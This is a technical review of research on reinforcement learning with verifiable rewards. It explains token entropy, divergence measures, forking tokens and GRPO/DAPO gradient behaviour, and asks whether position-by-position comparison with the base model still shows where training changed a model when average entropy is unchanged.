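# Whether reinforcement learning's changes at high-entropy tokens stay detectable when average entropy matches the base model

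## Background: token probabilities, entropy and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding tasks. The model generates several attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the better attempts more probable. As a side effect, the training usually lowers the model's entropy, which means that the model spreads its probability over fewer possible next words. This is so common that researchers came to treat low average entropy as a sign of this kind of training.

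Newer training methods keep average entropy close to its starting value, so the average no longer indicates that reinforcement learning took place. Anyone with access to the trained model and its base model (the model before the reinforcement learning under study) can still feed both the same text and compare their probabilities at every position.

### Next-token distributions and token entropy

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given all the text so far, it computes a score $z_j$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

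$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The user sets the temperature $T$. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. The software draws one token from the resulting next-token distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A response of 1,000 tokens therefore comes from 1,000 distributions, each depending on every token before it.

Token entropy measures the uncertainty of one such distribution:

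$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 nats. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.056 nats, and if one token is certain, it is zero. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy belongs to a position, not to a word. The same word can come from a nearly certain distribution in one sentence and a highly uncertain one in the next. Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens hold the probability, so a 99-to-1 split gives 0.056 nats whichever token is more likely.

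Average entropy, also called aggregate entropy, is token entropy averaged over the positions in a set of responses. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, compute it for $N$ responses of lengths $T^{(i)}$ as

$$\hat{\mathcal{H}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T^{(i)}} \sum_{t=1}^{T^{(i)}} H_t^{(i)}$$

This formula gives a short response the same weight as a long one. If one response has 100 tokens averaging 0.2 nats and another has 300 tokens averaging 0.4, the formula gives 0.30 nats, while pooling all 400 tokens gives 0.35. Two published averages are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

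### Measuring how far two models differ

Entropy describes one distribution at a time. To compare two, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected log-probability ratio between them:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

Suppose the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, so $P = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the trained model has moved to $Q = (0.9, 0.1)$. Then $D_{KL}(P\|Q)$ is 0.51 nats but $D_{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 0.37, because each averages over a different distribution. $D_{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite when $Q$ gives zero probability to a token that $P$ allows.

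The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

JS divergence is symmetric and ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, for distributions with no token in common. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of RLVR by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses it for these reasons and sets the threshold for high-divergence positions at 0.1. In the example above, the move from an even split to 90-to-10 has a JS divergence of 0.102, just above this threshold.

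### Forking tokens

Entropy varies widely from token to token within a piece of reasoning. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answer questions from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, at temperature 1. Of the more than one million response tokens they collected, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so the choice of token was practically fixed. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which is close to the entropy of a coin toss between two tokens.

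They then looked at which tokens had the lowest and highest average entropy, leaving out those that occurred 100 times or fewer. The lowest averages belonged to word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions, where spelling or syntax leaves little choice. The highest belonged to words that connect one step of reasoning to the next. "Wait", "however" and "unless" mark a contrast or a change of direction, "since" and "because" introduce a reason, and "suppose" and "assume" start a new line of argument. At the start of a sentence in a proof, a model might write "since" and continue from the last result, or "wait" and go back to check it. Wang and colleagues call tokens at such positions forking tokens, because the text could continue in several ways.

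Calling a high-entropy token a fork suggests that the choice of token affects where the reasoning goes. To test this, positions above 0.672 nats were sampled at one temperature and all other positions at another. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. This is good evidence that high-entropy positions matter as a group, though it doesn't show that each one is a fork. For example, a position split evenly between "so" and "thus" has high entropy, but the choice may have very little effect on the reasoning.

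*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses an older and stricter definition, in which a forking token is one that leads to dramatically different text once generated, whatever the entropy at its position. Finding such tokens takes a lot of compute because it requires resampling many completions from each position of a response. *Forking Fast* (2026) develops an estimate that takes less compute. The distribution over final outcomes typically changes little for long stretches and then jumps, sometimes after a single token, but with few samples a real jump is hard to tell from noise.

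Work on RLVR often defines forking tokens as the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. Because this cutoff is relative, a fifth of all positions will count as forking tokens in any model, even one that is nearly certain everywhere.

### How RLVR adjusts the probabilities

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name RLVR. The method gives a fixed reward when a program verifies that the answer is correct, and no reward otherwise. For school mathematics, the program only has to extract the last number from the response and compare it with the answer key.

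The algorithm that most of the later work builds on is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model generates a group of responses, and each response $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

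If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones. All tokens in a response get the same advantage, whether a decisive "wait" or a closing bracket, because the checker doesn't identify which step made the answer right.

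GRPO limits how far the model moves in two ways. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. It also clips each update, using the ratio between each token's new probability and its probability when the model generated the response. Once the ratio leaves the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ in the direction the update pushes it, the token stops contributing to the update. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

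Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, noticed that this rule restricts increases in probability much more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it is clipped. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. They therefore raise the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and leave the lower one at 0.2, a change they call clip-higher. The unlikely token can then reach 0.0128 in one round of updates, and the gain can compound over many rounds. They also drop the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

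Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the main alternative to reinforcement learning, and often the stage before it. It trains the model to imitate given responses by raising the probability of each token in them. *DeepSeekMath* puts the two methods in one framework, where each update multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the responses come from a fixed dataset. In GRPO the coefficient depends on the advantage and can be negative, and the responses come from the model itself.

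### Entropy collapse

Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly in their first runs with standard clipping, until the responses to some questions were nearly identical, a pattern called entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, documents a typical case in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The guide describes a feedback loop in which rewarding successful responses concentrates the distribution, so the model samples fewer alternatives and later updates have fewer and fewer alternatives to reinforce.

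In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out when an update lowers entropy. They summarise the result in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for their code, which says that rewarding an already likely token lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.325 nats. Raising the likelier token's probability to 0.95 cuts the entropy to 0.199, while raising the other's to 0.2 increases it to 0.500. In their runs, the rewarded tokens were mostly already likely, and entropy fell steadily.

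The same work gave the main reason for reading low entropy as a trace of reward optimisation. Across many runs with no control on entropy, Cui and colleagues fitted benchmark performance $R$ to entropy $H$ with the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

On this account, a model's performance rises as its entropy falls, up to a limit of $b - a$ at zero entropy. If this relationship always held, the entropy a model had lost would show how much reward it had gained. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports consistent evidence. After a round of reinforcement learning on each half of a dataset split by reward, the high-reward half showed substantially lower entropy at the first token of the response.

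This reading is weak as a general inference, though, because entropy can fall even when there is no reward to optimise. Park and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of training, that the upper clipping limit pushes entropy down even if the rewards are random, and they found the same tendency in experiments. SFT also lowers entropy. In *DeReason* (2026), a base model began at about 2.0 nats, while a version that had been through SFT began reinforcement learning at about 0.30. Reinforcement learning straight from the base model ended below 0.10.

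The measurement also depends on the text used. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a median of 0.02 nats for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats for the same model on ordinary web text.

In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that low entropy alone did not reliably identify the questions a model had practised on during reinforcement learning, because it also appeared on questions the model had never practised. *LaRA* (2026) argues that signals from a model's outputs are unreliable in general, and examines internal activations instead. Both papers try to detect individual questions in the training data, which is a narrower task than detecting whether a model went through reinforcement learning at all.

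Unchanged average entropy also does not rule out successful reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept a model's average entropy near its starting value throughout RLVR. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and it surpassed that of a run without entropy control.

### Three separate questions

If training keeps average entropy at the base model's value, does comparing the trained and base models position by position still show localised changes? Detecting those changes can mean three things, and each requires different evidence.

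The weakest claim is that the two models differ. A single position where their next-token distributions differ by more than rounding error establishes this, whatever their average entropies are. Almost any further training would produce such a difference, so we learn little from finding one.

A stronger claim is that the difference is concentrated at a small fraction of positions. Testing this requires the full distribution of divergences across positions, because different patterns can have the same average. For example, a mean JS divergence of 0.01 could come from a divergence of 0.01 at every position, or from a divergence of 0.2 at one position in twenty and zero elsewhere. Only the second pattern is localised. Checking whether the affected positions are also the forking tokens requires the base model's entropy at each one.

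The strongest claim is that reinforcement learning caused the difference. A divergence value alone does not show which kind of training produced it. A developer who has the checkpoints from just before and just after an RLVR run already knows the cause from the training log. For a model of unknown history, the cause has to be inferred from the pattern of divergence, which works only if SFT and other kinds of training leave a recognisably different pattern.

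## Why policy-gradient training changes few token positions

GRPO and DAPO give every token in a response the same advantage, but the size of each token's update also depends on how likely the model already was to write that token. If the model was almost certain to write it, the update is close to zero, whether or not the response earned a reward.

### The size of one token's update

GRPO and DAPO are policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to a weight $w$. In DAPO, $w$ is the advantage multiplied by the importance ratio, which is the probability ratio that clipping limits. Clipped tokens have a weight of zero. If the model sampled token $k$, the gradient on the score $z_j$ is

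$$w\,(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - p_j)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=k]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. The push on the sampled token's score is proportional to $1-p_k$. The other scores get pushes in the opposite direction, which also add up to $1-p_k$. The total size of the gradient, known as its L1 norm, is therefore

$$\|\nabla_z J\|_1 = 2|w|(1-p_k)$$

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also by the Qwen Pilot Team, proves this for DAPO and uses it to explain why RLVR changes so few tokens. With $|w|=1$, a token with probability 0.99 gets a gradient of size 0.02, and a token with probability 0.5 gets one of size 1.

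To see what this means for a whole position, we can average the factor $1-p$ over the tokens the model might sample there:

$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j) = 1-\sum_j p_j^2$$

This measure of update size is about 0.02 for probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and about 0.34, or 17 times as much, for (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Their entropies are 0.056 and 0.613 nats. Both measures are zero when one token is certain and grow as the probability spreads out, so large updates tend to fall at high-entropy positions. About half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues collected had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so most positions should get very little update of their own.

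Training changes these scores only indirectly, though, by adjusting the model's parameters. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the size of the gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $1-p$, provided that each layer shrinks or amplifies signals only within fixed limits. Those multiples can be far apart in a deep network, so the proof may constrain the gradient only loosely. But when Yang, Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, they found that the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p$.

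Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026) proved in *GMTS* that the ratio of the logarithm of gradient size to the logarithm of entropy tends to 1 as the probability of the sampled token approaches 1. In a small Qwen model, gradient size and entropy also fell roughly on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. The relationship was much looser between responses, because two tokens with the same entropy can have very different advantages.

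### From large updates to lasting changes

A position can get many large updates and still end up where it started, because updates from good and bad responses can cancel out. Suppose $A_j$ is the average advantage of responses that continue with token $j$, and $\bar{A}$ is the average over all continuations. Leaving aside clipping and the importance ratio, the net push on the score of token $j$ is

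$$g_j = p_j\,(A_j - \bar{A})$$

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates* derives this formula for a simplified model that chooses its whole response in one step, but the same algebra applies to a single position. With two possible tokens, the push is $p_1p_2(A_1-A_2)$. If the choice doesn't affect the answer, as with "so" and "thus", the push is zero, however high the entropy. If it does, the push is 0.25 times the difference in advantage at an even split, but only 0.0099 times at a 99-to-1 split. We should therefore expect the biggest changes where the model was undecided and the choice affected the reward.

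*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) provides some indirect support for this. In its training data, the low-entropy tokens of correct and incorrect responses had almost identical entropy distributions, but incorrect responses had more tokens in the high-entropy tail. This comparison covers only entropy values, not which tokens the model chose.

The softmax function concentrates the changes further. If training shifts the gap between two tokens' scores by 0.5, a 50% probability for each becomes roughly 62% and 38%. If one token starts at 99%, the same shift against it lowers its probability only to 98.4%. So even if training moved the scores by the same amount everywhere, the probabilities would change mostly at uncertain positions.

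All positions share the same parameters, so an update for one token also affects others. When Yang and colleagues updated only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 moved more than when they updated only the tokens above 0.75. In ordinary GRPO, slightly under half of the tokens above 0.75 in better-than-average responses became more likely after an update, although the update should have raised all of them. We can therefore use the gradient formula to predict where changes are likely, but a position can also change because of updates at other positions.

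SFT has the same factor $1-p$ as reinforcement learning, but its dataset may contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and it has no negative advantages to cancel the positive ones. These differences are a reason to expect SFT to change more positions, but they don't guarantee it.

### Rare tokens at confident positions

The formula for a single update contains the probability of the sampled token, not the entropy of the position. Improbable tokens are usually sampled at high-entropy positions, where the model spreads probability over several tokens. But a model that gives one token a 99% probability will still sample a different one about 1% of the time, and that token gets a very large gradient.

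The table compares three cases, each with $w=1$. The last column shows how much the sampled token's probability would rise if the scores moved by 0.1 times the gradient.

| Probabilities at the position | Sampled token | Entropy (nats) | Gradient size | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | the likely one | 0.056 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | the rare one | 0.056 | 1.98 | 0.002 |
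| 0.5, 0.5 | either one | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.025 |

The rare token gets almost twice the gradient of a token at an even split, but its probability rises by less than a tenth as much in absolute terms. Its relative increase is larger, at about 20% compared with only 5% for the token at the even split. "Training changes low-probability tokens" and "training changes high-entropy positions" are therefore different explanations that overlap, and which one fits better depends partly on whether we measure changes in probability or log-probability.

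*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that rewarding a rare token can also raise the probabilities of other unlikely tokens that the model didn't sample. If the model samples the third token at the position with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and gets a reward, the same small step changes the probabilities to 0.785, 0.157 and 0.058. The unsampled second token gains almost as much probability as the third.

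### What happens without rare tokens

Measurements of real training runs confirm that low-probability tokens produce a large share of the gradient. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates* found that, at an intermediate step of a DAPO run, these tokens accounted for most of the total despite being a small minority of the sample. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compared low-probability tokens with high-entropy ones. Tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient whose norm was 409% of the full gradient's, compared with 340% for high-entropy tokens and 50% for tokens with a probability above 0.8. These figures can exceed 100% presumably because each is an average over fewer tokens. The gradient from the low-probability tokens was also closer in direction to the full gradient, at an angle of 27.8 degrees, compared with 44.2 degrees for the high-entropy tokens.

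To test whether training needs these tokens, the Qwen Pilot Team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and applied top-p sampling while the model generated its practice responses. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. Even a mild setting of $p = 0.95$ substantially reduced performance compared with no filter, and stricter settings reduced it further.

This is good evidence that training needs rare tokens, but it doesn't show that their large gradients are the reason. The filter removes rare tokens at both confident and uncertain positions. At a setting of 0.95, a position with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 loses its only alternative, and one with 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 loses its third option. The filter also makes the practice responses more similar, which could hurt training regardless of the size of the gradients.

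### Training on forking tokens alone

Wang and colleagues tested the high-entropy explanation more directly. They trained models with DAPO but ignored the gradient from every token outside the top 20% by entropy. Their objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o^i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathbb{1}\left[H_t^i \ge \tau_\rho\right]\cdot \ell_t^i\right]$$

where $|o^i|$ is the length of response $i$, $\ell_t^i$ is DAPO's usual clipped term for one token, and $\tau_\rho$ is the entropy cutoff that leaves a share $\rho$ of the tokens in the batch. Setting $\rho$ to 20% keeps the forking tokens and multiplies everything else by zero.

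The largest model, Qwen3-32B, improved most. It scored 63.54% on AIME 2024 and 56.67% on AIME 2025, which is 7.71 and 11.04 points more than with ordinary DAPO. Qwen3-14B gained 5.21 and 4.79 points. Qwen3-8B hardly changed, averaging 54.23% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.71% for ordinary DAPO. All three models also wrote longer responses. When Wang and colleagues trained the 8B model on the other 80% of tokens instead, its performance declined markedly.

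The evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak. Ordinary DAPO failed on the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which got about 1% of the training problems right and began repeating words. Wang and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct responses from Qwen3-32B. Training on forking tokens then did better than training on all tokens, but both AIME 2024 scores were so low that the researchers consider the comparison less convincing than those with Qwen3.

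### Repeating the experiment

*GMTS* and three other papers have since compared the same 20% rule with training on all tokens: *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between papers, so only the two scores in the same row are comparable. "On-policy" means that the model learns only from responses it generated since its last update.

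| Source | Model and method | All tokens (%) | Top 20% by entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, DAPO | 66.59 | 70.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, DAPO | 61.40 | 64.39 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 53.71 | 54.23 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, clip-higher | 51.48 | 51.49 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, on-policy GRPO | 48.56 | 50.73 |
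| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, clip-higher | 56.16 | 55.88 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, on-policy GRPO | 57.43 | 57.51 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 34.39 | 34.35 |
| *GMTS* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 48.47 | 48.81 |
| *GMTS* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| *GMTS* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 41.06 | 40.01 |
| *GMTS* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 38.81 | 39.59 |
| *Which Tokens Matter?* | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 29.05 | 29.88 |
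| *Which Tokens Matter?* | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 18.53 | 17.86 |
| *Which Tokens Matter?* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 12.15 | 11.64 |

In the twelve later comparisons, the 20% rule did better six times and worse six times, mostly by less than a point. *GMTS* and *Which Tokens Matter?* used a single random seed, so their small differences may be noise. The later work supports the claim that a model can learn about as well from a fifth of its tokens, but not that it usually learns better.

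The large gains may still be real under the original conditions. None of the later runs used Qwen3-32B. Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, but they limited responses to 8,192 tokens during training, compared with 20,480 in the original experiment. The original 14B model trained on forking tokens had responses that averaged 11,814 tokens on AIME 2024. If the gains came from longer reasoning, the shorter limit would have prevented most of them.

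A more basic problem with inferring that forking tokens are special is that, at the size of Qwen3-8B, training on 20% of tokens works almost regardless of which 20% they are. Li and colleagues trained that model on a random 20% of tokens and got 42.60% accuracy, against 43.55% with all tokens. In a second setup, with more training data and different test sets, the random fifth scored 33.70% and the highest-entropy fifth 34.35%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On AIME, the hardest test, the highest-entropy fifth scored 1.84% and the random fifth 8.12%.

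The decline after training on the other 80% is stronger evidence for forking tokens. Training on a random 20% of tokens loses very little, so the decline must come from which tokens were missing. But *GMTS* ran the same test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found a smaller loss. The model improved from 13.03% to 35.81% without its forking tokens and to 41.06% with all tokens, so it kept about four fifths of the gain. The lower-entropy 80% also includes many moderately uncertain tokens. In the Qwen3-8B responses described earlier, about 30% of all tokens had an entropy between 0.01 and 0.672 nats, and the model could have learned a lot from these.

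Other work suggests that training on positions where the model is confident can also help. *TIP* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities at each position. Training on half of the tokens, chosen by the student's entropy, usually matched or beat training on all of them, but smaller shares often did worse. *TIP* attributes this drop to leaving out positions where the student was confident but its probabilities conflicted with the teacher's. RLVR has no teacher, so it can correct confident mistakes only when the model happens to sample a better token. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) keeps low-entropy tokens in RLVR but constrains their updates differently from those of high-entropy tokens, to preserve the base model's knowledge.

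Even a clear success for the 20% rule would show only that gradients from forking tokens are sufficient for learning. Ordinary training, which uses every token, might still change many other positions, with or without any effect on accuracy. Training on forking tokens alone can change other positions too, because all positions share the same parameters.

### High entropy or low probability

Researchers disagree about whether training should give low-probability tokens more weight or less. Yang and colleagues argue for less, because the gradients of unlikely tokens overwhelm those of likely ones. On logic puzzles, giving unlikely tokens less weight improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9% relative to GRPO. Removing likely tokens from training made GRPO significantly worse, which is hard to explain if only unlikely tokens matter.

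The Qwen Pilot Team argues for giving rare tokens more weight, and multiplies each token's advantage by $1+\alpha(1-p)$, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2. In its tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 42.12% with ordinary DAPO, 43.75% with more weight on rare tokens and 43.11% with less, although the run with less weight also used a stricter clipping limit. The difference was larger in how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct, at 62.33% with more weight and 53.63% with less. Since average accuracy can rise with either change, a rise is little evidence of which tokens training normally changes.

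Huang and colleagues noticed that GRPO gradually stops models from using words such as "wait" and "perhaps" when they are unlikely alternatives. Their method protects some of the least likely tokens in worse-than-average responses from being suppressed, which raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 57.43% to 60.17%. When they applied the same protection to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy instead, accuracy didn't improve, and average entropy rose briefly and then collapsed.

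Huang and colleagues also found that the highest-entropy tokens were often formatting or mathematical terms such as "sqrt", while the least likely tokens included many words that change the direction of the reasoning. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that "wait" and "however" are typical high-entropy tokens, but Wang and colleagues ranked words by their average entropy in a finished reasoning model's responses, while Huang and colleagues looked at the most extreme 1% of tokens from a base model at the start of training. Low probability isn't a reliable sign of a useful token either. When Huang and colleagues stopped filtering out the most improbable tokens, which are often irrelevant words, training collapsed.

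*Which Tokens Matter?* combines the two explanations in a Relative Surprisal Index, which compares a token's log-probability with the entropy of its position:

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log p(o_t)}{H_t}$$

The index averages zero over the tokens a model might sample at a position, and a strongly negative value means the sampled token was surprising even given the model's uncertainty. The least likely token in the (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) example has an index of −3.9, while the rare token in the 99-to-1 example has an index of −81. Training only on tokens with an index between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95 keeps the first token and drops the second, along with the most predictable tokens. This improved accuracy over GRPO by 2 to 3 points at all three model sizes. At 3 billion parameters, removing the lower limit eliminated the gain, and removing the upper limit eliminated most of it.

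The same paper also reports that, compared with entropy, the index picked out more of the positions with high JS divergence between the models before and after training. High entropy therefore seems to be a useful but incomplete guide to where a model will change.

### Whether the same positions stay uncertain

Wang and colleagues also checked whether training changes which positions are uncertain. They trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO for 1,360 steps, had the final model answer questions from six benchmarks, and calculated the entropy of each token in those responses under both the base and trained models. Of the trained model's top 20% of positions by entropy, 86.67% were also in the base model's top 20%. Two unrelated selections would overlap by about 20%, so the trained model is uncertain in mostly the same places. About 2.7% of all positions left the top group, and an equal number entered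 it.

Entropy also tended to increase more after training at positions where it was higher in the base model, while it stayed within a narrow range at low-entropy positions. We would expect this pattern if training mainly affects forking tokens.

But a position's distribution can change while its entropy stays the same. If the probabilities of two tokens go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the position's entropy stays at 0.325 nats and it keeps its place in the ranking, even though the other token is now more likely. The JS divergence between the two distributions is 0.37 nats, far above the 0.1 threshold for a high-divergence position. An overlap of 86.67% is therefore compatible with large changes both at positions that stayed in the top group and at positions that were never in it.

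## Which positions change, and what happens when their tokens are swapped

*Sparse but Critical* measures these changes by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions at every position of the same text. One was trained with DAPO, and the other, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO under tighter limits on how far the model could move from its starting point.

### How much of the text changes

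Each trained model answered every AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problem 32 times. The Qwen Pilot Team then fed the responses to the base and trained models and computed the JS divergence between their next-token distributions at each position. Both models had the same preceding text, so a divergence at one position couldn't come from differences in what they had written earlier.

On AIME 2024, more than 83% of positions had near-zero divergence from the base model under DAPO, and more than 98% did under SimpleRL. DAPO has no penalty for moving away from the base model, so such a penalty can't be the only reason most positions stay the same. The gap between the two models is harder to interpret because DAPO also raised accuracy much further, to 44.8% versus 25.5% for SimpleRL. When the team trained two smaller models that differed only in their upper clipping limit, the one with the tighter limit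 again changed fewer positions. An SFT version of Qwen2.5-32B changed noticeably more positions than DAPO did.

The exact percentages depend on how the team computed the divergence. Before comparing the distributions, the team applied the same top-p filter of 0.7 that the models used to generate text. Suppose the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.75 and the trained model gives it 0.95. The filter keeps only that token in both models, so the divergence is zero, even though the full distributions could differ by 0.042 nats. The filter can also exaggerate a difference. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 in the base model and 0.71 and 0.29 in the trained model, the filter keeps both tokens in the base model but only one in the trained model. This raises the divergence from almost zero to 0.12 nats, above the threshold for a high-divergence position.

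These distortions don't seem to explain the overall result. The team repeated the analysis on AIME 2025 without the filter, and the vast majority of positions still had near-zero divergence. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) pools the 64 most likely tokens from each model, which makes the cutoff much less important. Across ten combinations of base model, RLVR-trained model and dataset, the median per-position divergence ranged from 0.000011 to 0.00037. For comparison, changing two tokens' probabilities from 50–50 to 52–48 gives a divergence of 0.0002.

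The Qwen Pilot Team used responses from the trained models, so its results describe how the base model would have to change to write like the trained one. The same two models might diverge at a different share of positions on the base model's own responses.

### Where in a response the changes fall

Average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. The team links the early peak to decisions about how to approach the problem, and the late rise to the format of the answer and the decision to stop. In individual responses, however, large divergences appeared sporadically throughout.

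High-divergence positions often held common function words, terms related to reasoning and parts of equations, while low-divergence positions mostly held digits, operators and the structural parts of mathematical expressions. But "the" was among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions because it is so common, even though nearly all of its occurrences had low divergence. The same word can appear where training changed a lot and where it changed nothing, so counting particular words wouldn't replace comparing the distributions.

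The team also tracked the changes through a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing each earlier checkpoint with the base model on responses from the final model, at step 200. Divergence grew throughout training, and it grew fastest at the positions where it was already largest. The set of changed positions became more like the final set slowly at first, then quickly near the end. Some of that late rise is inevitable because the final checkpoint matches itself perfectly, but the pattern suggests that a checkpoint from the middle of a run can have a fairly different set of changed positions.

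### Whether the uncertain positions are the ones that change

The gradient formula predicts the largest changes where the base model's entropy was high. To check this, the team split positions at a JS divergence of 0.1 and looked at the entropies on each side. Positions below the threshold mostly had low entropy, but a noticeable share had high entropy and still hardly changed. We would expect this wherever the likely tokens lead to about the same reward, as with "so" and "thus".

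Above the threshold, which positions changed depended on the training method. SimpleRL's changes fell mainly at positions where the base model had high entropy. DAPO's changes covered a wide range of base entropy and included positions where the base model had been confident. Clip-higher makes changes at confident positions easier by raising the limit on a token's relative gain in probability per round of updates from the usual 20% to 28%. A token that starts at 1% and gains the maximum every round passes 50% after 16 rounds instead of 22.

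Other measurements show a closer link with entropy. *What Broke & Why* scored a greedy continuation, where the model always picks its most likely token, under a base model and its trained version. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and the size of the change in its log-probability was 0.95. The highest-entropy half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the top 10% for 70.3%. But part of this correlation comes from the measure itself. A token with a probability of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 in log-probability, while a token at 0.5 can gain 0.69, so there is little room for change at confident positions unless training makes the likely token less likely.

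Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this problem by comparing whole distributions. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer AIME problems and marked the 10% of positions where its distribution differed most, by KL divergence, from that of a GRPO-trained version. The base model's entropy was higher at a marked position than at an unmarked one about 95% of the time (0.945 for AIME 2024 and 0.960 for AIME 2025). How far into the response a position came barely distinguished marked positions from unmarked ones, scoring 0.547 and 0.572 on the same measure, where 0.5 is chance.

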